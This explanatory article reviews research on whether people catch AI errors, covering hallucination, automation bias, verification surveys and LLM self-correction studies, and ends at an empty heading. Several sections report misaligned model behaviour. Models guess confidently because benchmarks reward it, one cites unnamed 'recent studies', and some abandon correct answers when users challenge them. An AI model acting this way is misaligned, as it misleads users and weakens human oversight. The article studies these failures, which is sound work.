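# Do people catch errors in AI answers? Human review and self-reflection as safeguards

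## What has to happen for an error to be caught

Chatbots and AI search tools run on large language models (LLMs), which generate answers word by word from patterns in a very large body of training text. Some of these answers are wrong, and a wrong answer usually reads much like a right one. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a plausible-sounding statement that is false or that its sources do not support.

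Two safeguards could stop a hallucination before it reaches an essay, diagnosis or court filing. The model can criticise and revise its own answer, or a person can check the answer before using it. Human review means that a person reads AI output before it is used and may accept, correct or reject it. Verification means that a person tests an answer against something else, such as a source, a search or a calculation. Many errors get through because people review an answer without verifying it.

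### Why the errors are hard to see

Some error follows from the way models learn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares producing a valid statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. If someone used the model's own probabilities to sort an even mix of valid statements and random errors, some share would be sorted wrongly. When the model writes freely, its error rate is at least roughly twice that share, provided that there are far more possible wrong statements than right ones and the model's probabilities are reasonably calibrated. This is clearest for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays after the first stage of training. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3,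 an openly available model, for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Later training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance, but most of the tests that developers compete on give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore averages 0.3 points by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know". According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers for training also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and training reinforces that preference.

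Errors in AI answers lack the usual warning signs. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that models present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as facts. Absurd answers are easy to catch. According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (May 2026), the ones that slip past are plausible citations, mostly correct summaries and confidently wrong answers.

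Researchers disagree about how far developers could fix this. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a proof that no LLM can be free of hallucination across all inputs, and evidence that models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. The proof covers every possible input, so it doesn't show how rare errors could become on the questions people actually ask. Kalai and colleagues think it would help a good deal if tests stopped penalising "I don't know".

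### Why the checking falls to the user

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the evidence on how an organisation that offers an AI tool can respond to hallucinations. The organisation can make errors rarer before users see an answer, for instance by tying the model to a set of vetted documents or having staff read some outputs first. It can also help users spot errors, with disclaimers, source links and signs of uncertainty. A general notice that the chatbot can make mistakes is among the easiest measures to deploy, but it leaves users to work out which statements need checking and to check them.

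Courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers who filed AI-generated citations to cases that do not exist, treating the lapse as a professional's failure to verify. But a company cannot always pass the duty to verify on to the people who use its AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. An organisation can therefore be responsible for an error that only the reader of the answer has a practical chance to catch.

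Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that poorly designed oversight can make a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. Those means include time. Double-checking can use up the hours that the tool saved, as Axios notes, and an employer who rewards speed gives people an incentive to skip it.

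### From a wrong answer to a corrected one

Catching an error takes several steps, and a person can fail at any of them. The person must either notice the error because the answer clashes with something they know, or decide to verify the answer. If they verify it, the check has to reveal the error, which it will not do if the source does not cover the point or the person misreads it. Finally, the person has to reject or correct the answer. Gaube and colleagues describe similar preconditions for anyone who monitors an AI system: the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it, interpret it correctly and have the authority, skill and willingness to step in.

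An experiment from before the chatbot era shows that people can fail to catch an error at different steps. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 88 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. They could check each diagnosis by opening the system's readings. At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 11 students followed it. Six of them had not opened all the readings they needed. Four had opened all the necessary readings but could not correctly recall what they had just seen. One knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, but could not give a clear reason.

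Eleven people is a small sample, and these students had been trained to check and could see the evidence with a mouse click, whereas a chatbot user often has to find it. Still, a scenario study by Skitka in *Automation*, a report to NASA, is consistent with the result. She gave 70 students a case in which a flight computer and the engine gauges indicated problems in different engines, and told them how reliable each source was. When the students could plainly see both sources, they mostly followed the more reliable one and showed no general bias towards the computer. People who follow wrong advice seem more often to have failed to take in the contrary evidence than to have weighed and dismissed it.

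The steps can go into a formula. It is this reference's own simplification, and nobody has fitted it to data. Let

- e be the error rate, the share of AI answers that are wrong;
- v the chance that the person verifies a wrong answer;
- d1 the chance of detecting the error with verification, and d0 the chance without it;
- c the chance of correcting or rejecting the answer after detecting the error.

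The catch rate k, the share of wrong answers that the person rejects or corrects, is then

k = c[v·d1 + (1 − v)·d0]

and error uptake, the share of all answers that are wrong and end up in the person's own answer, decision or document, is e(1 − k).

In an invented example, e = 10%, v = 10%, d1 = 60%, d0 = 10% and c = 90%. Out of 2,000 answers, 200 are wrong. The person verifies 20 of these and finds 12 errors, then spots another 18 among the 180 left unverified. The person corrects 27 of the 30 detected errors, which leaves 173 wrong answers in use, or 8.65% of all answers. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

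| Change to the invented figures | Catch rate | Error uptake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 8.65% |
| Better checks: d1 rises to 90% | 16.2% | 8.38% |
| More checks: v rises to 50% | 31.5% | 6.85% |
| Every wrong answer verified: v rises to 100% | 54.0% | 4.60% |
| A better model: e falls to 5% | 13.5% | 4.33% |

Better checking methods do little when hardly anyone checks. On these numbers, halving the model's error rate reduces error uptake slightly more than verifying every answer does. But the inputs would probably change in practice. People presumably verify the answers that look odd, so the errors they skip may be the hardest to spot. Axios suggests that people might also stop checking altogether if models become accurate often enough. Someone who verified everything would have an error uptake of 4.60% with the original model. If the error rate halved and that person then stopped catching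 errors, uptake would rise to 5%.

### Automation bias

Long before LLMs, researchers used the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, studied airline pilots in simulated flights and applied the term to errors people make when automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) then compared people with and without a computer aid in a simulated flight task. The 80 volunteers were students, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The experimenters told all of them that the instruments were fully reliable, and told those with the aid that it was good but fallible. When the aid failed to report an event that the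 gauges showed, its users missed about 41% of such events, against 3% for people who had only the gauges. These are omission errors, and overlooking a symptom because an AI-written clinical note left it out resembles them. When the aid prompted a wrong action, its users complied about 65% of the time even though the instruments contradicted it. This is a commission error, and accepting a chatbot's false statement resembles it. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found complacency about automation in both novices and experts, and found that simple practice did not overcome it.

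### What the catch rate leaves out

A reviewer's catch rate means little unless we also know how many correct answers they reject, because someone who rejects every AI answer catches 100% of the errors. Accepting wrong AI output is called overreliance, and rejecting correct output is called underreliance. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the search for inaccurate outputs as a problem of signal detection, the theory of how people distinguish a signal from noise. On this view, reviewers can catch more errors by getting better at telling wrong answers from right ones or by becoming more suspicious of every answer, but suspicion alone also makes them reject more correct answers.

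Overall accuracy can hide both missed errors and right answers that a reviewer wrongly changed. If 90 of 100 AI answers are right, a reviewer who accepts them all has a catch rate of 0% and finishes with 90 right answers. A reviewer who corrects six of the ten wrong answers has a catch rate of 60%, but also finishes with 90 if they replace six right answers with wrong ones.

Something like this happened in the flight task. Skitka's NASA report describes what appears to be the same experiment. Students with the aid did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for students without it. Their gains came from the 88 events where the aid was right. On the six events where the aid stayed silent, they missed an average of 2.44, while the unaided students missed 0.18. Whether the gains outweigh the extra misses depends on how serious a missed event is, which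 the total score doesn't measure.

### Trust, checking and decision

A study of whether people catch errors may record what people say about their trust, whether they check, or what they decide. A result for one of these measures does not carry over to another. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish trust, which is a state of mind, from reliance, which is a behaviour, and note that people can also rely on AI because they want to save time. Nearly all the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed measured reliance. Few measured scepticism directly, and many inferred the steps leading to the outcome from the outcome itself.

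What people say about an automated aid can differ widely from how they act on it. Aviation Today describes simulator trials in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available, and the same pilots said on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. The students in Skitka's flight task underestimated their aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, but they still followed most of its wrong directives.

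People can also regain trust in an aid without checking it less. In the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students who saw the aid fail early lost trust in it, then slowly regained some as it worked well again. Their checking did not decline as their trust recovered, and they opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% among students who had seen no failure.

Someone whose final answer matches the AI's wrong answer may have adopted it from the AI or may have believed it already. To distinguish these cases, some researchers collect people's answers before showing them the AI's advice, then count how often they switch to it.

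### Two senses of reflection

"Reflection" can refer to two different safeguards. Self-reflection here means that a model criticises and revises its own answer, which aims to lower e before the answer reaches anybody. A reflection prompt is a message or step that asks a person to stop and think before accepting an answer. It leaves the answer unchanged and aims to raise v, or perhaps d0, since a person who pauses may notice something odd without looking anything up. The two safeguards can interfere with each other. If self-reflection mainly removes the clumsy errors, those that remain will be harder to notice unaided, and the person's catch rate will fall even though their habits have not changed.

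## Self-reflection by the model and the errors it removes

When a model reviews its own answer, it can turn a wrong answer into a right one, and it can also do the reverse. Let r be the share of wrong answers that the model repairs and h the share of right answers that it spoils. If e is the error rate before the review, the error rate afterwards is

e′ = e(1 − r) + h(1 − e)

so the review helps only if e·r is larger than h(1 − e). In an invented case, a model with an error rate of 10% repairs 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 4% of its right ones. It ends up slightly worse, at 10.6%, because it had nine right answers to spoil for each wrong one it could repair. The more accurate a model already is, the less damage it can afford.

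### Three loops around a medical question

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models via Self-Reflection*, developed a detailed procedure of this kind for medicine. They first asked five models medical questions directly and examined 250 of the answers. Some contradicted the facts. One stated that Noonan syndrome is not inherited, when each child of an affected person has a 50% chance of inheriting it. Some ignored the question. One model answered a question about repeat heart operations in people in their eighties with advice on vitamin C for smokers. Others stayed on topic but did not answer the question.

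The procedure has three loops. In each, a low score sends the model back to rewrite.

The knowledge loop comes before any answer. The model writes a paragraph of background knowledge on the question, and a scorer rates how factual it is. The scorer adds up the log-probabilities that a language model assigns to the paragraph, token by token (a token is a word or part of a word):

F = Σ log P(kₜ | k₁ … kₜ₋₁, T(D, Q))

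Here kₜ is the token at position t, Q is the question, D is a set of one to three sample questions with good background paragraphs, and T is a prompt that combines them with a description of factuality. The threshold is −1.0. The score is presumably an average per token, since hardly any paragraph could reach −1.0 as a sum. A score of −1.0 would then correspond to a typical token probability of about 37%. If the paragraph scores lower, the model receives the score, the threshold and a message that empirical evidence does not strongly support the text, and it rewrites the paragraph. The message is misleading, because no step checks the paragraph against evidence. The score measures how predictable the paragraph is to a language model.

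In the consistency loop, the model answers the question in one paragraph, using the background knowledge it has just written. A separate tool, CTRLEval, uses fill-in-the-blank tasks to score how well the answer agrees with that knowledge. If the score is below −5.0, the model is told that the agreement is low and revises the answer.

The last loop tests whether the answer addresses the question. Sentence-BERT, a small model that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, compares the answer with the question. Ji and colleagues call this entailment, but it measures similarity, and a false answer can be very similar to its question. If the score is below 0.8, the whole procedure starts again with new background knowledge. Each loop runs at most three times, except ChatGPT's knowledge loop on one dataset, which runs once.

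One question in the paper is whether the carbon dioxide level in a newborn's exhaled breath tracks the level in its arteries, for infants of extremely low birth weight in their first week. When Vicuna, an openly available model, answered directly, it said the breath measurement may not be reliable. With the loops, Vicuna first writes a paragraph on measuring carbon dioxide in newborns. To illustrate with invented scores, suppose this paragraph scores −1.4, so Vicuna rewrites it, and the new version passes with −0.8. Vicuna then answers from the new paragraph, and the answer passes with −2.0 for consistency and 0.85 for similarity. In the paper, Vicuna's answer after the loops was that the two measurements correlate and are likely to be reliable indicators of each other. This corrected conclusion matches the reference answer, but the reference also specifies good agreement for breath readings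 between 30 and 50 mmHg, a range that Vicuna's answer leaves out.

Self-reflection may also make an answer more confident without adding a source. In another example, ChatGPT was asked whether the shape of a blockage on a scan can distinguish a free-floating clot in the carotid artery from plaque. It first replied that it could find no evidence for this and recommended consulting a specialist. After the self-reflection loops, it wrote that "according to recent studies" shape analysis can play a significant role, but it named no study. The new conclusion matches the reference answer, but if it had been false, a reader would have found it harder to catch than a hedged claim.

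### How much the loops improved the answers

Ji and colleagues used five sets of medical questions. PubMedQA takes its questions from the titles of research articles, MedQuAD takes them from websites of the US National Institutes of Health, and MASH-QA covers consumer health. MEDIQA2019 and LiveMedQA2017 come from research competitions. The models, all from 2023, were ChatGPT, Vicuna, Alpaca-LoRA and two models with extra medical training, MedAlpaca and Robin-medical. The researchers dropped Robin-medical before testing the self-reflection loops because its answers were poor. For example, when they asked it who can get eczema, it produced four multiple-choice options and picked one.

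The main automatic measure, MedNLI, uses a model trained on biomedical text to score each answer 1 if it agrees with the reference material, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 if it does neither. The table gives the average scores for two of the models tested.

| Dataset | Vicuna, direct | Vicuna, with loops | ChatGPT, direct | ChatGPT, with loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 0.468 | 0.638 | 0.585 | 0.682 |
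| MEDIQA2019 | 0.840 | 0.893 | 0.747 | 0.807 |
| MASH-QA | 0.810 | 0.838 | 0.769 | 0.790 |
| MedQuAD | 0.841 | 0.850 | 0.800 | 0.832 |
| LiveMedQA2017 | 0.548 | 0.673 | 0.644 | 0.846 |

The weakest starting point saw the largest rise: Alpaca-LoRA went from 0.094 to 0.464 on PubMedQA.

Human raters found smaller differences. Ji and colleagues took 50 PubMedQA answers that Vicuna produced directly and 50 that it produced with the loops, and had three crowd workers judge each. The share of sentences that contradicted the sources, or that the workers could not verify, fell from 8.69% to 7.38% for Vicuna and from 8.06% to 6.33% for ChatGPT. The loops therefore left most of the factual errors that people could find. The share of answers that skirted the question fell from 6.04% to 2.00% for Vicuna, but only from 18.00% to 17.33% for ChatGPT. With 50 answers and three raters, that last difference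 is a single judgement. The raters could consult reference texts, but they were not selected for medical training.

The researchers also tested the procedure with parts removed. When Vicuna wrote background knowledge and answered from it, without any scoring or rewriting, it averaged 0.452 on PubMedQA, slightly below its direct answers. ChatGPT dropped to 0.518, also below its direct answers, so on this measure the benefit came from the scoring and rewriting. Vicuna reached 0.638 when the prompt named the quality that needed improvement, but only 0.494 when it made a general request to refine the text. *HaluEval-Wild* (2024) also found that hallucination rates generally fell when models reflected on their answers, and fell further when the prompt described the type of hallucination to look for.

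The evaluation favours the loops in two ways. CTRLEval is both one of the scorers in the loops and one of the measures of their success, so a better CTRLEval score afterwards is weak evidence that the answers improved (MedNLI does not have this problem). The loops can also call the model many times, while the direct answers had one attempt each, so any method that uses several attempts might have produced part of the gain.

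### Asking the check questions separately

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which the model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test the draft's claims, answers them, and then writes a final version that takes the results into account. When asked for politicians born in New York, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg. It then asked itself where each was born, answered Chicago and Boston, and left both out of the final list.

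If the model answers the check questions with the draft still in its prompt, it tends to repeat the draft's mistakes. For example, a draft that lists Clinton among people born in New York makes the model more likely to answer "New York" when asked where she was born. Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore use what they call the factored version, which puts each check question in a new prompt without the draft or the other questions. A further version adds a step in which the model compares each check answer with the draft.

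They tested these versions with Llama 65B, an open model from 2023. For short biographies, an automatic fact-checker rated 55.9% of the facts in the ordinary answers as supported. This rose to 60.8% when the model answered the check questions with the draft in view, 63.7% when it answered them separately, and 71.4% when it also explicitly compared those answers with the draft.

The final versions also lost some correct material. The biographies shrank from 16.6 facts to 12.3 on average. Multiplying by the shares above suggests that unsupported facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5 per biography and supported ones from about 9.3 to 8.8, which is a good trade-off. The trade-off was worse on 56 questions that asked for people of a given profession born in a given city. In the most precise version, wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68 per question. Correct names fell from 0.59 to 0.38, a loss of more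 than a third, which the researchers describe as relatively small.

The method works because the check questions are easier than the original task. On the lists of people, about 17% of the names in the drafts were right, but the model answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly. Open questions ("Where was she born?") gave better results than yes/no questions ("Was she born in New York?"), and in informal tests ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever claim a yes/no question contained.

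*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research up to May 2024, found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves on general tasks using only their own prompted feedback. It classed Chain-of-Verification as an exception because each name on a list can be checked by itself, whereas many real tasks have no parts that can be checked this way.

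### Repairs and damage

Several early studies had reported large gains from self-correction, but some of them stopped the process as soon as the answer matched the answer key. The model therefore couldn't change a right answer to a wrong one, so h was zero by design. On a multiple-choice test, the instruction to try again also reveals that the first choice was wrong. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated such experiments with and without the answer key. With the key, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.8% to 89.7% on a test of common-sense reasoning. The table shows the results without the key, when the models had to decide for themselves whether to change an answer.

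| Model | Test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | School maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | School maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | Common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | School maths | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Common sense | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
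| Llama 2 70B | School maths | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | Common sense | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

Some of these differences are small. GPT-4-Turbo's drop from 84.0% to 83.0% is only two questions, because every model except GPT-3.5 answered just 200 questions per test. Much also depends on how the review request is worded. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify its answer and explain, instead of asking it to report any serious problems, its maths score fell by just one question. But none of the three wordings they tried made GPT-4-Turbo or Llama 2 more accurate.

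A small net change in accuracy can hide many changed answers. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on 74.7% of the 1,319 maths problems, so about 330 answers changed over the two reviews, yet the number of correct answers fell by only about 16. Huang and colleagues found that more of the changed answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. On the 1,221 questions of the common-sense test, accuracy fell by 37.7 points after the first review, so that review turned at least 460 right answers into wrong ones. They attribute this to the test's wrong options, which often look somewhat relevant, so a request to look for faults can push the model towards one of them.

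Huang and colleagues also found that a poor first prompt can make self-correction look better than it is. An earlier study had reported that self-correction raised a model's score from 44% to 67% on a task of writing text that includes a given set of words. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirements clearly in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

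According to *The Dawn After the Dark* (2024), reflection made the smaller Llama 2 models doubt correct answers and began to reduce factual errors only at around the size of the 70B version. Even then, it helped much more with general questions than with finance or science. But reflection lowered Llama 2 70B's scores by more than 25 points on both of Huang and colleagues' reasoning tests. Size alone therefore doesn't determine whether reflection helps, and a benefit on factual questions need not extend to reasoning.

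In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, answer medical exam questions step by step. Each model then reviewed its own reasoning as a critic, up to ten times or until it judged the reasoning satisfactory.

| Question set | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after | GPT-4o-mini before | GPT-4o-mini after |
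|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, US licensing exams (1,273 questions) | 87.80% | 88.80% | 74.80% | 76.00% |
| HeadQA, Spanish specialist exams (244) | 91.39% | 90.57% | 79.10% | 79.10% |
| PubMedQA, research abstracts (500) | 70.80% | 69.00% | 71.60% | 69.60% |

When the changes are converted into numbers of questions, GPT-4o gained about 13 correct answers on the US exams, lost two on the Spanish ones and lost nine on the abstracts, for a net gain of about two out of 2,017. GPT-4o-mini had a net gain of about five. Zhan and colleagues report only net changes, so r and h remain unknown. Accuracy mostly levelled off after the first few reviews, though GPT-4o-mini's sometimes went up and down.

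Ji and colleagues' loops had produced clear improvements on the same dataset, PubMedQA, but the two results are compatible. Ji and colleagues measured whether free-text answers from weaker models agreed with a reference, so an answer could improve by becoming relevant or coherent. GPT-4o took a multiple-choice test, where reflection could raise its score only by changing a wrong choice to the correct one. Ji and colleagues' loops also used separate scorers to decide when to rewrite, while GPT-4o had to make that decision itself.

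Some medical studies of self-correction could not have detected whether it makes good answers worse. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evaluating Large Language Model Applications* (2024) describes one in which researchers asked three chatbots to correct only those answers about short-sightedness that had already been rated poor. In practice nobody marks the bad answers beforehand, so a model that reviews its own work has to review the good ones too.

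### Why a second look misses the same errors

A person with separate knowledge who checks a model's answer will share only some of the model's gaps, but a model that checks itself has the same gaps both times. This is called correlated error. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong. An independent checker who misses 20% of the errors leaves 20 of them. If the model checks its own answers, and whatever caused an error usually also keeps the model from noticing it, the model might miss 80% and leave 80. These invented figures show why a checker's general accuracy is a poor guide to how many errors it will find. That depends on how well it does on the questions the model first got wrong.

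Sometimes a model gets a fact wrong in one answer but right when asked a different question, as with Clinton's birthplace, and a well-designed check can then recover it. With rare facts, the model may not know the right answer at all. Ji and colleagues examined 100 answers and found that the topics of the problematic ones appeared less often in printed books. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that Perplexity, an AI search tool, still beat Chain-of-Verification on very rare facts because it could retrieve them. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) says that without outside data, Chain-of-Verification may confirm wrong answers in engineering, where the details are specialised and often change.

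Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tried to separate errors that a model cannot correct from errors that it merely does not correct. He planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and recorded how often the model still arrived at the right answer. His measure of the difference is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when the error is in the user's message)

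A model that recovers from 80% of errors made by the user but only 28% of errors that appear to be its own has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. Across 14 open models without built-in reasoning, the average was 64.5%, even though some of the errors were as simple as a wrong sum. Two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In several standard collections of training examples, the typical answer contains no word such as "wait" or "however" to introduce a correction. When he added "Wait" after the planted error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average.

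Every item in these tests contains an error, so they can't show whether the extra word would also make models change right answers. Planted errors may also be easier to recognise than a model's own. Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as if they came from a user. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, so they could have corrected that share in their own answers. The other 90% or so may be gaps in knowledge, though the test cannot prove it.

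When GPT-4o reviewed its first answers to the medical questions, it approved more than 85% of them in each set. On PubMedQA, about 146 of its 500 first answers were wrong, and it reconsidered fewer than 75 answers in total. So even if every reconsidered answer was wrong, it approved more than 70 wrong answers at the first review. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the model may use the review to justify its original reasoning instead of challenging it. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) tested whether a model that reflects on a failed attempt then fails in the same way again.

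Newer "reasoning models" write out long working before they answer, and they often recheck a result as they go. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined this rechecking in eight open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b. They collected 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each model and used another LLM to mark every point where the working reached a possible answer. Human raters checked a sample of these marks and judged 94% correct. The researchers then compared each possible answer with the next one.

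More than 90% of the reflections left the answer as it was, right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first possible answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the total, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The net effect was positive, unlike in Huang and colleagues' experiments, but small. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where reflection might have been more useful.

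Training on examples with a lot of reflection produces better models, but apparently mostly by improving their first answers. Kang and colleagues trained two smaller models on solutions that ended at either the first or the sixth possible answer. The longer examples raised final accuracy by 4.05 points, of which 3.75 came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. So when a model seems to double-check itself, that is weak evidence that its answer has been seriously tested. This analysis covers only maths and only what happens after the first possible answer, so it doesn't count mistakes that a model may well catch earlier in its working.

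Taking the most common answer from several independent attempts can be more accurate than having the model review a single attempt. Huang and colleagues had an early version of GPT-3.5 solve the school maths problems nine times, and the most common answer was right 88.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a single attempt. Debate between copies of the model, using the same number of responses, reached 83.0%. Voting works if the right answer recurs while the wrong ones vary, but it can't correct an error the model makes every time. Comparing the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai would at least have shown that it was guessing.

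### What outside feedback adds

According to a survey by Kamoi and colleagues, models revise their answers well if they are reliably told what is wrong, but they are bad at working this out for themselves. When a model writes a computer program, for example, it can run the program and see whether it fails. This test doesn't rely on the model's own judgement, so it is less likely to repeat the mistake the model made when writing the code. Search engines and logic software can also provide feedback. The survey found wide agreement that models can correct themselves with such help, provided that its source is reliable and suits the task.

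Ji and colleagues' procedure uses partly external feedback, since two of its three scorers are separate from the model that writes the answer. But none of the three looks anything up. They can detect that an answer is off topic or conflicts with the background paragraph, but an answer based on a false, plausible paragraph can pass every test.

A fair comparison has to give the model the same help with its first answer as with its correction. Kamoi and colleagues criticise studies that let the model search the web only while it was correcting itself, since it could have searched before answering. Better answers in such a study don't show that reflection contributed anything beyond the search, though someone who just wants accurate answers may not care when the model searched.

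Further training is another way to improve feedback. Many of the methods in the survey needed more than 100,000 examples of feedback, written by people or by a stronger model. *Med-HEAL* (2026) instead collects human judgements about errors and puts them into the prompt. A medical model answers questions about patients' health records, and then an automated judge and human reviewers identify the hallucinations and explain them. When another model later gets a clinical question, the system retrieves examples that show where the earlier reasoning went wrong and how to correct it, and the model uses them to criticise its own answer. People thus review errors once, in advance, and the model draws on their work afterwards. One would expect this to help most with errors that resemble the ones already collected. (Developers can also show one model's criticism to a human reviewer, which raises different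 questions and comes later.)

### "Are you sure?"

Users can prompt a model to review its answer by asking whether it is sure. Researchers have also used such requests to test reliability. In one study described in the 2024 survey of medical applications, researchers asked "Are you sure?" after questions modelled on the US medical licensing exam. In another, researchers politely asked chatbots to check their answers about eye symptoms.

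Asking a model whether it is sure can change its answer, even though the question contains no information about the answer. *Are You Sure?* (2023), the paper on the "FlipFlop" experiment, had models answer a question, challenged the answer, and then asked for a final one. Some challenges were neutral, such as "Are you absolutely certain about that?" Others invoked the authority of a teacher who had called the answer wrong, or of a user with a doctorate in linguistics who doubted it. The researchers included a model on a task only if its first answers beat random guessing by at least five percentage points, since a model that is guessing has little accuracy to lose. The challenges led to drops in performance, as the paper's full title states. In terms of the formula above, the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

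An invented example shows what a user can learn by challenging a model's answers. A model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. When challenged, it changes half of its 100 wrong answers and a fifth of its 900 right ones. Of the 230 answers it changes, 180 were right. So if the model changes an answer, the original was still more likely right than wrong. If it keeps the answer, the chance that the answer is right rises only slightly, from 90% to about 94%. The figures would differ for other models, and the user doesn't know them.

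Asking "Are you sure?" tests an answer only against the model that produced it, so it isn't verification in the sense used here, though it may feel like checking. If the model apologizes and gives a new answer, that is a good reason to look at a source, but it doesn't show which of the two answers is right.

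## How often people check AI answers

It is hard to say how many people question an AI answer, even just by asking "Are you sure?", or look something up to check it, because researchers have measured checking in different ways. Some ask people about their habits, some read what people type after receiving an answer, and some record which pages people open. The figures run from about 8% to about 72%, and much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers counted as a check.

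### What people say they do

In April 2026 the cybersecurity company F-Secure surveyed 1,500 consumers, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. According to F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), 29.9% of chatbot users regularly check the answers, 34.6% only sometimes do, and 35.5% rarely or never do. Yet 89.5% regard checking as their own responsibility. The report's headline figure, 70.1% who check "only sometimes, rarely, or never", combines people who sometimes check with people who never do.

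F-Secure sells security products, so it benefits when consumers feel exposed. Its report is also inconsistent about what these figures mean. The 35.5% are described in one place as people who rarely or never check answers that "sound confident", and elsewhere as people who rarely or never check answers in general. The 89.5% hold themselves "fully or mostly" responsible in one sentence and accept "full or partial" responsibility in another. Partial responsibility is easy to accept, so the gap between what people think they should do and what they do may be narrower than it looks.

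National Law Review's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* reports a survey in which 17.4% of AI users said they always verify AI-generated information, and only about 12% said they rarely or never do. Fewer people can claim to check "always" than "regularly", which would explain why the first group is smaller than F-Secure's group of regular checkers. But F-Secure also found about three times as many people who "rarely or never" check, a category both surveys report. The wording of the questions may have contributed to this difference, since "information" brings facts and figures to mind, while "answers" also covers recipes and draft emails. F-Secure may also have asked only about confident-sounding answers, which people are least inclined to check.

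Neither survey observed people checking answers. People may overstate how often they check because it sounds responsible, and hardly anyone keeps count. The Social Science Research Council, summarising a survey about links in AI search answers, cautions that some people's reports may differ from what they do.

People also count several different things as checking. When F-Secure asked how they check, 76.8% said they search online, 53.5% said they rely on their own knowledge, and one in five said they ask the same chatbot again (respondents could choose more than one method). Relying on one's own knowledge can catch an error, but in the earlier formula it falls under d0, the chance of detecting an error without verification. So the 29.9% who regularly check probably include some people who read critically but look nothing up.

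### Where the 92% figure comes from

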